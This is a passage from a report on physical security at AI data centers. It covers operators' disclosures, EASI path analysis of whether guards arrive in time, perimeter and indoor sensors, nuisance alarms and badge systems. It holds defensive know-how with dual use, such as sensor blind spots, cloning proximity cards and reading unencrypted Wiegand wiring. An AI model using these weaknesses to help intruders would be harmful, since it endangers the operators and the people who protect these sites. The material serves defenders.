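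The most specific physical measure reported at OpenAI was fingerprint scanning, which controlled entry to offices or sensitive labs. The reports are much less clear about data centers. The Decoder mentions stricter entry rules there, while Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, mentions more physical security and guesses that this means guards. Wilkins also describes airlock-style doors, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes air-gapped computers, which are cut off from outside networks. Wilkins may have misunderstood "air-gapped", so the airlocks are doubtful.

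OpenAI's job advertisements indicate what physical security it wants at its data centers. *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* lists vehicle controls, barriers, secure doors, mantraps, cameras and a system that combines alarms, entry records and video. The person hired would also train on-site security teams and audit the sites. *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* describes a role that includes defining security standards for several kinds of site, which suggests that OpenAI was still writing or revising those standards when it posted the job.

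For sites abroad, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. It doesn't say whether it would also approve people who could enter the building without an account on any of those systems, such as a local guard or electrician.

Anthropic has published more about its security, though most of it concerns computers. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes layered security, monitoring and guest management at its offices, along with secure destruction of storage media. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security, but its examples are all digital or procedural, such as multi-factor authentication and audit logs. Its February 2026 risk report includes physical attacks among six main categories of threat, but none of the ten notable controls in that report is a physical barrier, guard or search.

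A non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, calls for regular sweeps for intruders and listening devices, and for testers to attempt break-ins. RAND's SL3 includes similar measures. Anthropic said many of the plan's security measures were already in place, but it didn't specify which ones, how often it would sweep or whether the sweeps would include data centers.

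By August 2026, Anthropic considered new computing capacity a growing security problem because it came from providers with uneven security. The company also said that no leading AI developer could yet stop nation-state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report. That assessment covers security as a whole, so it doesn't show how well any one building would withstand a break-in.

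### How reliable these accounts are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. They rarely publish performance figures, such as how many test intruders their guards catch or how often their alarms fail. Outside auditors examine some of the controls, and the latest such audit report listed in Microsoft's overview dates from February 2025. The more detailed account of Google's doors dates from 2020 and that of Amazon's outer fence from 2015, and either company may have changed its practice since.

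General descriptions can also hide differences between sites. Microsoft wrote in an older blog post that tall fences "typically" enclose the whole perimeter, but its current description omits "typically." The company may have upgraded the sites that lacked such fences, or a writer may have shortened the sentence.

The accounts are least reliable for new campuses that companies build in a hurry. In its job advertisements, Anthropic described its data center security group as "still in build mode" and asked for someone who could work without mature playbooks. It expects the person who prepares new campuses to rewrite security requirements that can't be met on a real construction schedule. Anthropic's *Data Center Physical Security Lead* also calls for balancing security, efficiency and construction timelines. A rewritten requirement could be more practical and just as strong, or it could be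 weaker. The advertisements show that Anthropic is aware of the problem and is hiring people to deal with it, but they can't show that any particular campus was secure when it opened.

During construction, a site may also hold expensive equipment before its permanent defenses are in place. Anthropic makes the same employee responsible for temporary security, contractor vetting and protecting equipment already on site. This is a sensible response to the Security Industry Association's finding that some perimeter systems weren't working when data centers opened.

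Companies may have controls that they don't disclose. Anthropic (2026) says it removed some details from its public safety roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. That is a good reason to keep patrol schedules and camera positions secret, but a weaker one for withholding every performance requirement. For example, a cloud operator could publish a response time limit like those for SCIFs, which are public and don't reveal where the guards are.

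In the table below, "confirmed" means that an operator has specifically described the control as part of its own practice, not that an outsider has tested it at every site.

| Status | Control | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Fence, cameras and guard patrols | Google and Microsoft describe all three |
| Confirmed | Biometric check to enter the building | Google uses iris scans; Microsoft doesn't name the type |
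| Confirmed | Metal detection into and out of the server floor | Microsoft only |
| Confirmed | Cameras on the front and back of every rack | Microsoft only |
| Confirmed | Minimum period for keeping video | Microsoft only: 90 days, unless local law differs |
| Confirmed | Server-room door alarms and badging out | AWS |
| Confirmed | Quarterly access reviews | Microsoft; AWS reviews access "regularly" |
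| Claimed without detail | Perimeter protection at each Amazon site | AWS says it depends on the location |
| Claimed without detail | Cameras, motion sensors and biometric scanners at all Equinix sites | Equinix gives no numbers or performance figures |
| Claimed without detail | Cameras and access controls at Meta | Meta describes data centers only in general terms |
| Claimed without detail | Stricter entry rules at OpenAI's data centers | The Decoder reports them but doesn't describe the rules |
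| Claimed without detail | Sweeps for intruders at Anthropic's premises | Anthropic gives no frequency or locations |
| Not disclosed in these accounts | Armed guards | Google, Microsoft and AWS describe guards but not whether they carry weapons |
| Not disclosed in these accounts | Response times | Microsoft and AWS describe constant alarm monitoring but give no time for guards to arrive |
| Not disclosed in these accounts | Two-person rule on the server floor | Microsoft escorts visitors; Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, but not to be in the room |

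## Calculating whether guards arrive in time

The cloud operators' accounts omit response times, so an outsider can't tell whether their barriers would delay an intruder long enough for guards to arrive. Nuclear sites have the same problem, and the usual calculation comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, introduced a version simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) covers the calculation in an appendix, *EASI Model*.

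### Detection, delay and response as numbers

The method compares the time an intruder still needs with the time the guards need. Sandia's teaching material, the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), defines the quantities roughly as follows:

- The probability of detection is the chance that a sensor or person notices the intruder, that the signal reaches whoever evaluates alarms, and that they correctly judge it to be real. Analysts multiply the three. A sensor that picks up nine intruders in ten is worth only 0.72 if staff wrongly dismiss a fifth of its real alarms.
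- Delay is the time an intruder needs to get past a barrier, cross an open area or finish a task at the target.
- Response time runs from the alarm until enough guards are in position to stop the intruder. It includes judging the alarm, calling the guards, fetching equipment and traveling. Analysts should use a figure the guards can reliably meet, which is normally longer than their average.
- The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time.
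- The probability of interruption is the chance that an alarm at or before that point brings the guards in time.
- The probability of neutralization is the chance that the guards, once they have arrived in time, actually stop the intruder, who may surrender, flee, be captured or be killed.

System effectiveness is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralization.

Neither the total delay of the barriers nor the overall chance of detection is a good measure on its own (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, 2007).

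### A worked example

The site and figures in this example are invented. An intruder crosses the fence of a data center, breaks through the building door and the door of a data hall, and then carries out a task at a rack. The intruder still needs 540 seconds to finish when the fence sensor can detect them, 480 when the building door sensor can, and 360 when the hall door sensor can. The sensors have detection probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, respectively. All three send alarms to the guards over the same link, which delivers an alarm with a probability of 0.95.

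Suppose the guards take 300 seconds. All three sensors count, because each leaves the intruder needing more than 300 seconds. The chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002, so the chance that at least one detects the intruder is 0.998. Multiplying by 0.95 for the link gives a probability of interruption of about 0.95. In general:

Probability of interruption = C × [1 − (1 − D1) × (1 − D2) × … × (1 − Dk)]

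C is the probability that the link works, D1 to Dk are the detection probabilities along the route, and k is the critical detection point.

| Response time | Sensors that count | Chance that at least one of them detects the intruder | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | Fence, building door, hall door | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 400 seconds | Fence, building door | 0.98 | 0.93 |
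| 500 seconds | Fence | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 900 seconds | None | Not applicable | 0 |

The sensors work just as well in the last row as in the first. In about 95% of break-ins, the guards would still learn that someone was inside, but they would always arrive after the intruder had finished, because nothing would delay the intruder long enough after detection.

The 300 and 900 seconds happen to match the ICD 705 response limits for open and closed storage. A site that relies on the police could wait much longer for a response. In an illustrative response schedule from Whitehead and colleagues, a team of five guards arrives after 3 minutes and the local police after 30.

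The table also makes the change in the probability of interruption look more abrupt than it would be. The probability is 0.76 with a response time of 539 seconds and zero with 541, but intruders' and guards' times vary by more than that. EASI therefore lets the analyst enter an average and a standard deviation for each time. If the gap between the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time had a standard deviation of 100 seconds, the probability for a 400-second response would fall from 0.93 to about 0.84, because the guards would sometimes be late even after an early alarm.

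### Where an improvement helps

Better detection helps at or before the critical detection point, and more delay helps after it. If the guards in the invented example take 400 seconds, even a perfect sensor on the hall door would not improve the probability of interruption. A locked cage that delays the intruder by another minute would raise the time left at the hall door to 420 seconds. An alarm from the existing sensor there would then give the guards enough time, and the probability of interruption would rise to 0.95. An extra minute of climbing before the fence sensor goes off would not change the probability.

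*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) describes a site with good door sensors where the probability of interrupting a saboteur is only 0.35. The saboteur crosses an area watched by a camera with a detection probability of 0.3, then breaks through two doors whose sensors each have a detection probability of 0.97. The guards take about 4 minutes to respond, but the saboteur needs only about 3.6 more minutes once the first door sensor goes off. Improving the camera's detection probability to 0.8 raises the probability of interruption to 0.75. Keeping the original camera but cutting the response time to 2 minutes raises it to 0.91.

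The cheapest solution depends on the site. Posting guards closer to the data hall would shorten their response time, but the operator has to pay them every year, while most of the cost of a stronger wall comes at the start. Whitehead and colleagues estimated that a nuclear plant that needed 10 fewer guards per shift, at $175,000 a year per guard, would save $210 million over 40 years, before subtracting the cost of the engineering that replaced them. A data center might have a much shorter life, which would reduce the savings.

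### Finding the weakest path

The calculation so far covers one route, but an intruder can choose another, so analysts draw an adversary sequence diagram. It divides the site into areas from the public road to the target and lists every way to cross from one area to the next, including walls, roofs, ducts and loading doors as well as normal entrances. Each target needs its own diagram unless several share a location. At an AI data center, the drives that store the model's weights, the servers that run the model and the devices that hold the encryption keys could be separate targets.

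A diagram can show that an intruder could skip a layer. If a data hall shares a wall with an ordinary corridor, an intruder can avoid the guarded anteroom by breaking through that wall. The diagram also shows where the operator has spent money on the wrong part of a boundary. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of a costly vault door in a wall that hand tools could penetrate in seconds.

A typical nuclear facility has hundreds of possible paths, according to the International Training Course, and the intruder may use force, stealth or deceit at each barrier. Software can search these combinations. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes an early program that examined every path to find the ten most vulnerable. The path with the lowest probability of interruption determines the whole site's rating. That path can change with the guards' response time,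 so an operator that changes its guard arrangements has to repeat the search.

The search assumes that intruders know every sensor, barrier and response time, and that they move quietly until the guards can no longer arrive in time, then rush. This is probably too pessimistic for a burglar, but sensible for an intelligence service that has spent months studying the building.

The analyst also has to decide when the intruder has succeeded. Under a strategy of denial, guards must arrive before the intruder completes the sabotage or takes the target. Under containment, they only have to stop a thief from leaving the site, so the journey out also counts as delay. This squares the number of possible paths, so 100 ways in become 10,000 ways in and out. Barriers the thief broke through on the way in cause no delay on the way out. Containment can work against someone carrying a drive, but an operator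 can't rely on it if the intruder could send a stolen key out electronically from inside.

### What the model leaves out

For an insider whose badge opens every door, the detection probabilities are close to zero, so the probability of interruption is too, no matter how fast the guards are. Insiders can also start partway along the path: a technician with permission to be in the data hall has already passed all three sensors in the invented example. Insiders can also spread a theft over weeks, so there may be no single break-in to interrupt.

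The course therefore has a separate analysis, done with worksheets, for insiders who act alone. To account for an insider who helps outsiders, analysts lower the detection or delay figures, lengthen the response time or reduce the number of guards available. The insider may also be a guard. The course cites a study of incidents in commercial industry in which security staff made up about 41% of the insiders who acted against their own sites, though it warns that there isn't enough data to say the same of the nuclear industry.

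Deception is hard to quantify for a similar reason. A visitor with a forged badge and a plausible repair job may get through a checkpoint as quickly as an employee. A path model can include this only if the analyst can estimate how often guards would notice the deception. That estimate is much less certain than the time a door resists a saw, which engineers can measure.

Alarms can also fail together. The worked example assumes that all three sensors share one link to the guards, so if it fails, all three alarms fail, and adding sensors can't raise the probability of interruption above 0.95. Bennett and Sasser's formula assumes that each alarm's communication succeeds or fails independently. With the same figures, it would give 0.995 for a 300-second response and 0.965 for 400 seconds. At 300 seconds, assuming independence cuts the apparent chance of failure from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 200.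 An attacker may cause such a failure on purpose. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) found that earlier methods assessed physical and computer security separately, so they didn't model an attack in which hackers disable a sensor before someone breaks in.

The result is also very sensitive to how long the intruder needs at the rack. Suppose a well-prepared intruder in the invented example needs 210 seconds less there than the operator assumed, leaving only 330 seconds at the fence, 270 at the building door and 150 at the hall door. The probability of interruption would drop from 0.95 to 0.76 with a 300-second response, and from 0.93 to zero with a 400-second response. Pulling out a drive or attaching a small device may take far less time than sabotaging a reactor, so a data center can't simply copy a nuclear plant's delay figures.

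Finally, the model counts late detection as worthless, which makes sense if the intruder wants to blow something up. But if a spy wants to plant a recording device and leave unseen, an alarm five minutes too late would still prompt the operator to search the racks, replace the keys and perhaps find the device before it had recorded anything useful. For this kind of intruder, the operator should also calculate the chance of ever detecting the visit, including through later inspections. Late detection is worth much less if the intruder has already copied the weights.

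### Simulation, and the case against precise numbers

A high probability of interruption does not mean the guards would win. Whitehead and colleagues define the probability of neutralization as the share of many identical engagements that the guards win, counting an engagement as a win even if both sides die. In their simplest example, one guard and one attacker exchange shots that each hit half the time, and the guard wins two-thirds of the engagements by this definition. If guards in the invented example had a neutralization probability of 0.9, a 300-second response would give a system effectiveness of about 0.85. Unarmed guards facing an armed team might have a neutralization probability close to zero, so arriving quickly would achieve little.

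There is no accepted standard method for estimating this probability. The course teaches students to multiply the result for a path by a crude estimate based on numbers, weapons and arrival times, but calls this "now-discredited". Practitioners instead turn the path into a detailed scenario and simulate it. They may start with experts around a map, then use a computer simulation in which people control the guards and attackers, and finally stage an exercise at the site. Site exercises are too expensive to repeat often, so Whitehead and colleagues recommend using them to train guards and check other estimates, not to calculate a probability directly.

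Simulation can also estimate how uncertain the result is. EASI accepts uncertain times but produces only a single probability. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* describes software that estimates the uncertainty in that probability by running the calculation with randomly varied inputs (Monte Carlo simulation). It also covers intruders who collude with an insider. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) extends the approach to many paths and lets the critical detection point move. These methods show how much the answer depends on known uncertainties, but they can't correct an inaccurate detection probability in the inputs or add an attack that nobody thought of.

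The latter problem is more serious. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) examined security at US nuclear weapons sites and found no comprehensive analytical basis for identifying which strategies a creative attacker might use, or how likely each one is. It concluded that more precise numbers were not the solution. Wyss's *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (2022) similarly argues that calculating risk from a probability of attack is possible but probably not useful.

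Path analysis partly avoids this criticism because it assumes that an attack happens and estimates only whether the defenses would stop it. But the software can't find a door or a tactic that the analyst left out. The main remedy is scenario analysis, in which experts with limited knowledge of the site devise attacks against it, and the operator tests its defenses against several quite different plans. The National Research Council similarly recommended taking the attacker's perspective and considering a wide range of capabilities and tactics.

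For a data center, the calculation is most convincing when it shows that the guards will arrive too late. If they need 15 minutes and the intruder needs 9, no plausible change to the sensor figures will get them there in time. A 0.95 probability of interruption is much weaker evidence that the design works. According to the course, very high results on every path probably mean that the analyst used unrealistic figures, and the probability of interruption is mainly useful for ranking paths until field tests confirm it.

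## Detecting intruders with fences, sensors and cameras

To calculate whether guards will arrive in time, an operator needs to know the probability of detecting an intruder at each boundary. At most boundaries, detection starts with a sensor that responds to a physical change, such as a shaking fence, an interrupted beam of light or a warm body crossing a room. Many sensors respond to a deer in the same way as to an intruder, so a person or a computer has to decide whether each alarm is real. At a large site, harmless alarms can outnumber real ones by thousands to one.

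### Fences, vehicle barriers and lighting

Most fences delay a determined intruder only briefly. They are more useful for keeping animals and passers-by away from the sensors and directing people and vehicles to the gates. Nuclear sites often have two parallel fences, with sensors in the cleared strip between them. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advises operators to level and drain this strip and keep it free of weeds, because water, plants and animals all cause alarms.

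Vehicle barriers stop trucks that could drive through a fence. To earn K12, an older US rating, a barrier has to stop a 15,000-pound truck traveling at 50 miles per hour. Barriers work only while intact, so operators need to inspect them for tampering.

Lighting helps guards and ordinary cameras see what set off an alarm. It should be even, because a person is hard to make out in a dark patch beside a bright one. Thermal cameras, like those around Google's sites, detect heat and need no light.

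### Outdoor sensors

Each type of sensor has its own blind spots and its own sources of harmless alarms.

| Sensor | What it detects | Common harmless causes of alarms | Main gap and usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence vibration | Climbing or cutting | Wind, hail, loose fence fabric, rattling signs | People who cross without touching the fence; add a ground sensor inside it |
| Buried cable | A disturbance in a radio field | Running water, moving metal, groups of animals | The field is only about 1 meter high; add a taller sensor |
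| Microwave | Movement between a transmitter and a receiver | The start of heavy rain, rippling puddles, a moving fence | Dips in the ground and the area beside each unit; level the ground and overlap the beams |
| Active infrared | An interrupted beam of invisible light | Thick fog, snow, flocks of birds | Low ground under the bottom beam; add a hard surface or buried cable |
| Radar | Radio waves reflected by a moving object | Rain, waves, birds | Rocks and buildings block it; add a sensor with another view |
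| Laser scanning (lidar) | Laser light reflected by an object, which shows its position | Fog, snow, blowing leaves | Solid objects block it; add radar or another scanner |
| Thermal camera with software | A difference in temperature | Animals, plants moving in the wind | Glare from the sun or too little contrast; add radar |
| Ordinary camera with software | A change in the picture | Shadows, a shaking camera, sudden changes in light | Darkness or too little contrast; add lighting or another type of sensor |

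A fence sensor usually waits for several disturbances within a set time before it raises an alarm. Requiring more disturbances reduces alarms from the wind but makes it easier to miss a careful climber. Some systems also become less sensitive automatically as the wind rises. Bowen and colleagues warn that in a strong wind these systems may stop detecting intruders without the operator knowing. They would rather have the operator notice the extra alarms and take other measures, which could include posting a guard.

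A buried-cable sensor consists of two cables with small holes in their shielding. Radio energy leaks from one cable to the other, and a person walking above them changes how much energy the second cable receives. The cables can follow uneven ground and are hidden from view. Some versions can locate an intruder to within a meter or two. Wet soil conducts electricity better than dry or frozen soil, so operators often have to recalibrate the system as the seasons change.

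A microwave beam covers a long, flat strip of ground between a transmitter and a receiver, which can be up to about 120 meters apart. The beam is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, so neighboring beams need to overlap. Staff test whether a beam would detect a small person crawling by pulling an aluminum sphere about 30 centimeters wide through it.

An active infrared sensor has two columns with several beams between them. It ignores very short interruptions, so a single bird usually won't set it off. Bowen and colleagues recommend spacing the columns at most 80 meters apart where fog is common, instead of the usual 100.

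Radar can cover a much larger area, but it needs a clear view. At one Sandia test site, rocks blocked part of the radar's view, according to *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (2021).

### Sensors on doors and in data halls

The most common door sensor pairs a magnet on the door with a switch on the frame. A simple one costs about $10 and is easy to defeat. In a balanced magnetic switch, a second magnet inside the switch offsets the one on the door, so bringing another magnet close also causes an alarm. Bowen and colleagues describe a common requirement that the switch raise an alarm once the door has moved an inch, but not if it has moved half an inch or less. Worn latches and hinges cause most of the switch's nuisance alarms. Large roll-up doors, like those on many loading docks, are especially hard to keep aligned.

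A door switch can't detect someone who comes through the wall, so an operator may add motion sensors inside. Passive infrared sensors detect the heat of a moving person and work best when someone walks across their view, while indoor microwave sensors work best when someone walks toward or away from them. Installers should therefore mount the two separately and aim each for the direction of movement it detects best.

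Infrared and microwave motion sensors are both difficult to use in a data hall. Hot exhaust air can disturb an infrared sensor, and cooling fans can trigger a microwave sensor. Metal racks block microwaves, leaving areas the sensor can't cover, while thin walls let microwaves through, so someone in the next corridor may set off an alarm. Technicians also work in many halls around the clock, and motion sensors can't tell an authorized technician from an intruder. The sensors are most useful in rooms that should be empty, such as a locked storage room or an unstaffed hall.

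### What a detection rate means

A sensor's probability of detection is the chance that it raises an alarm when someone crosses its zone under stated conditions. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that the US Department of Energy calls raising the alarm "sensing". The department uses "detection" only when someone has also assessed the alarm. The path calculation uses this broader meaning, so the probability entered there is usually lower than the sensor's own.

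A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind. A false alarm has no identifiable cause and may mean the equipment is faulty. Published rates sometimes combine the two. For example, *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) counts any alarm that an intruder didn't cause as a nuisance alarm.

Under NRC guidance for nuclear plants, a perimeter system should detect an intruder who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they walk, run, crawl, jump or roll. The goal is a 90% probability of detection at a 95% confidence level, with no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. A zone is typically up to 100 meters of perimeter.

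Testers usually check the detection goal by trying to cross 30 times and requiring an alarm every time. A sensor that detects 90% of attempts would pass only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). Passing is therefore good evidence that the true detection rate is above 90%, at least for the places, weather and ways of moving that the testers tried.

A retest rule can weaken this evidence. For fence sensors, Bowen and colleagues let testers count a missed attempt as a success if two more attempts at the same place both cause alarms. If the attempts are independent, a sensor with a true detection rate of 0.9 would then pass about 56% of the time. Passing would give 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 0.77.

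### Why nearly all alarms are harmless

Suppose a site has 60 sensors and each produces one nuisance alarm a day, for a total of 21,900 a year. If there is one real intrusion that year, and the sensors have a 0.9 probability of detecting it, then on average about one alarm in 24,000 is real.

Guards have to deal with an alarm every 24 minutes on average, day and night, and almost none of these alarms are caused by intruders. After months of this, guards may start dismissing alarms without looking, as they did at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant before protesters broke in. Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* also warns that a high nuisance alarm rate significantly undermines detection.

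More sensitive sensors would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if they raised the detection probability from 0.9 to 1, only about one alarm in 22,000 would be real. Cutting nuisance alarms by nine-tenths instead would raise the share to about one in 2,400.

Nuisance alarms also come in bursts. Russell's 2025 plan shows a radar screen from a brief rain shower, with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. Even at a site that meets its target on average, alarms can overwhelm the guards during a storm, when an intruder is already harder to see.

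### Pairing sensors

An operator can connect two sensors so that they raise an alarm only if both detect something. This reduces nuisance alarms but makes the pair easier to defeat, because an intruder has to avoid only one of them. Bowen and colleagues give the example of two indoor sensors, each with a detection probability of 0.95. If the sensors fail independently, requiring both to detect an intruder lowers the probability to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Letting either sensor raise the alarm increases it to 0.9975, but the guards then get the nuisance alarms from both. Bowen and colleagues therefore prefer two separately mounted sensors for high-security sites.

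Requiring both sensors in a pair to trigger before raising an alarm can greatly reduce nuisance alarms. If each sensor has one nuisance alarm a day, at unrelated times, the two will go off within 30 seconds of each other only about once every four years. A site with 60 such pairs would have about 15 nuisance alarms a year, compared with 21,900 from 60 single sensors. The real number would be higher because a gust of wind or a deer can set off both sensors at once, so the best pairs combine sensors with different sources of nuisance alarms.

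In *Design and Evaluation of the ReKon™*, Dabling, Andersen and McLaughlin (2013) tested fence, infrared, ground and video sensors together on a section of barrier at Sandia. They compared three ways of combining the sensors: an alarm from any sensor, alarms from particular sensors within 30 seconds, and machine learning. They concluded that adding sensors in the usual way would significantly increase nuisance alarms. The company developing the barrier paid for the work.

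Sandia and the company Management Sciences have since developed software called deliberate motion analytics (DMA). It combines signals from several sensors by place and time, works out the path of each moving object, and raises an alarm only if the object appears to be moving toward the site on purpose. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reports these trials:

| Trial | Nuisance alarms before combining | Nuisance alarms from DMA | Detection |
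|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, July to December 2015 | More than 150,000 from radar and video | 1 | Exceeded Energy Department requirements for people walking, running and crawling |
| D.C. Cook nuclear plant, on Lake Michigan, 61 hours in early 2022 | Thousands from radar | None from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife to meet the department's limit | Exceeded the requirements except for runners, who needed a faster sensor |
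| Waterford nuclear plant, 15 days in August 2022 | Thousands from rain and hundreds from birds, all from radar | None from rain, less than one a day from birds | Exceeded the requirements where the radar had a clear view |

If each of 60 zones had one nuisance alarm every six months, as DMA did in the 2015 trial, the site would have 120 a year. With the same single intrusion and a 0.9 probability of detection, about one alarm in 134 would be real. Guards could reasonably be expected to investigate every alarm.

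However, these are the developer's own results, and the exact figures need some caution. Russell also gives "over 150,000" as the number of nuisance alarms in a 28-hour desert test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The two plant trials are more informative because they include failures. They also suggest that the software handles rain more easily than animals, which, like intruders, move with a purpose.

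The NRC asked for a test of whether intruders could exploit weaknesses in DMA. In 2025, Russell planned for specialists from several agencies to try to get past it in March or April 2026, and expected any weaknesses they found to be classified. Horowitz concluded in April 2026 that nuclear plants could use DMA, but would need performance tests and probably exemptions from existing rules. He also noted that a single act might disable the sensor.

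The DMA system may still appeal to data center operators because of its cost. Russell estimated that, for a square site with 400-meter sides, it would cost 40% less than a conventional perimeter with 34 microwave units, 17 cameras and 48 lights. But it needs a 40-meter clear zone instead of a 9-meter one, which a data center close to a road or another building may not have room for.

### People and software watching video

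Video helps guards judge whether an intruder set off an alarm. The NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* requires nuclear operators to make this judgment because sensors can react to harmless causes. Bowen and colleagues recommend that an alarm reach the guard's screen within two seconds. The screen should show live video and a recording that starts about five seconds before the alarm, because the intruder may already have left the live picture.

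People are poor at watching video continuously for rare events, and their performance declines over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bowen and colleagues consider even eight cameras very difficult for one person to monitor. If a single screen shows them in turn, the guard misses seven of the eight views at any moment. Their assessment is a practical judgment, not a measured rate of missed intruders, but it is a good reason not to rely on guards watching screens to detect intruders.

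Software can monitor every camera all the time. A basic system compares successive frames to find pixels that have changed. More advanced software groups the changing pixels into objects and uses their size, speed and direction to determine whether each is a person. Someone far away may fill only 0.25% of the picture, so installers have to calibrate the software for distance. The software generally works better indoors, where there is no rain and the light is steadier.

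Bowen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that video analytics software was definitely not better than human sight and judgment. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but Russell's 2025 Sandia plan describes video analytics still producing many nuisance alarms while scanning a grass field in the wind. For its 2026 tests, Sandia planned to combine a commercial video analytics product with radar and lidar.

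Sandia didn't make that video product, so its experience is better evidence than a vendor's accuracy figure. But a data center operator can't infer from that experience how often the product would miss someone at a different site. The operator would need to test it there at night, in bad weather and with people trying not to be noticed.

### Drones

A drone can fly over the fence, the buried cable and the microwave beam. It could photograph the site, drop a small device on a roof or damage outdoor cooling equipment. The operator therefore has to watch the air as well as the ground, and include roofs and outdoor equipment in searches.

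Radar can detect a drone, while a radio receiver can pick up signals between the drone and its pilot. The two methods complement each other because a drone that follows a programmed route may not transmit anything, and birds can look like drones on radar. Sandia planned in 2021 to combine them, and Russell's 2025 plan reports better detection and fewer nuisance alarms in its drone tests. However, guards have less time to respond after detecting a drone than after detecting an intruder on foot, and they may have no lawful or safe way to bring the drone down. They can still look for the pilot and search wherever the drone went.

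### Protecting the security system itself

An attacker may be able to misuse cameras and door controllers without entering the site. Verkada managed its customers' cameras over the internet, so the activists who got into them in 2021 didn't have to break into each customer's network separately.

At an AI data center, such access could reveal when guards patrol, which doors technicians use and which areas the cameras don't cover. An attacker who could also change settings might be able to hide an alarm or unlock a door. The detection probabilities from earlier tests would then no longer apply.

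Bowen and colleagues recommend a network used only for security, with no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary network. If the door system needs badge records from elsewhere, staff can import them through a temporary or one-way connection. They also recommend encrypting links between sites. The guide advises against wireless sensors at high-security sites because an attacker could jam them.

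A separate network doesn't stop someone from opening a cabinet or cutting a cable inside the site. Equipment therefore needs tamper alarms, and the system should constantly check that each line still works. The guide also calls for a second alarm station, with separate cabling, so that one failure can't stop the whole system. To guard against an insider, the system should require approval from both stations before a sensor or lock is switched off, and it should prevent operators from deleting alarm records.

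This isolation makes remote maintenance and software updates harder, which matters for a company with dozens of sites. Such a company can still monitor them all from one place over encrypted links reserved for security. Letting an outside supplier control the cameras and doors over the internet is riskier, because a breach at the supplier could affect every site at once.

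## Verifying identity with badges and biometrics

Sensors can detect a person but not identify them, so a data center also has to check identity at its doors. The usual check is a badge, with a fingerprint, iris, face or palm scan at more sensitive doors. Researchers have published ways to copy many common badges, and replacing a flawed system often takes years. Even a badge that nobody can copy may let in the wrong person if staff enrolled an impostor or forgot to cancel a former employee's access.

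### From the card to the lock

When someone holds a card near a reader, the reader sends information from the card to a controller, a small computer that should be on the protected side of the door. The controller checks whether that cardholder may use the door at that time. If so, it releases the lock.

Reading a card shows only that the card, or a copy of it, is near the reader. A PIN or biometric check provides evidence about who is holding it. NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, which covers the ID cards of US federal employees and contractors, distinguishes authentication (establishing who someone is) from authorization (determining where they may go). Neither shows how many people walk through once the lock opens.

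The simplest cards, known as 125 kHz proximity cards, transmit the same number every time a reader's radio field powers them. Anyone who captures that number can copy it to another card, and the controller can't tell the two cards apart. Schneier (2007), in *Cloning RFID Chips Made by HID*, described how a researcher demonstrated this on cards from HID, a leading manufacturer. Security Magazine's *The State of Physical Access Control* (2018) reported that 44% of the security directors and consultants in a survey still relied on such cards. In a more recent HID survey reported by Campus ID News, one in three companies still supported them.

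Better cards contain a secret key. The system sends the card a random number, the card uses its key to compute a reply, and the system checks the reply. An eavesdropper gains little by recording the reply, because the next random number will be different. NIST says reading a fixed number from a card gives "little or no" confidence in the cardholder's identity, and has since removed that method from its federal card specifications. It rates a guard's visual check of the card similarly low.

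Companies are gradually switching to smart cards. *Excelling at Security Controls and Visibility* (2026), a survey by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that their use had risen by 20 percentage points in three years, to nearly 50%.

### The wire behind the reader

A strong card gives much less protection if the reader sends the cardholder's number over an unprotected wire. Many readers use Wiegand, a wiring standard from 1976 that carries data in one direction without encryption, so someone who gets at the wires can copy the number. According to Security Sales & Integration (2022), 98% of businesses still used Wiegand fully or in part. Readers work for 15 to 20 years, so businesses often have no immediate financial reason to replace them.

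The modern alternative is the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), which two manufacturers developed in 2008 and which became an international standard in 2020, according to SDM Magazine. It lets the reader and controller communicate in both directions and can report tampering. Axis Communications' *Why choose OSDP over Wiegand in access control* says it also supports AES-128, a widely trusted form of encryption. The encryption comes from OSDP's Secure Channel mode, so a buyer whose contract specifies only "OSDP" may not get an encrypted connection.

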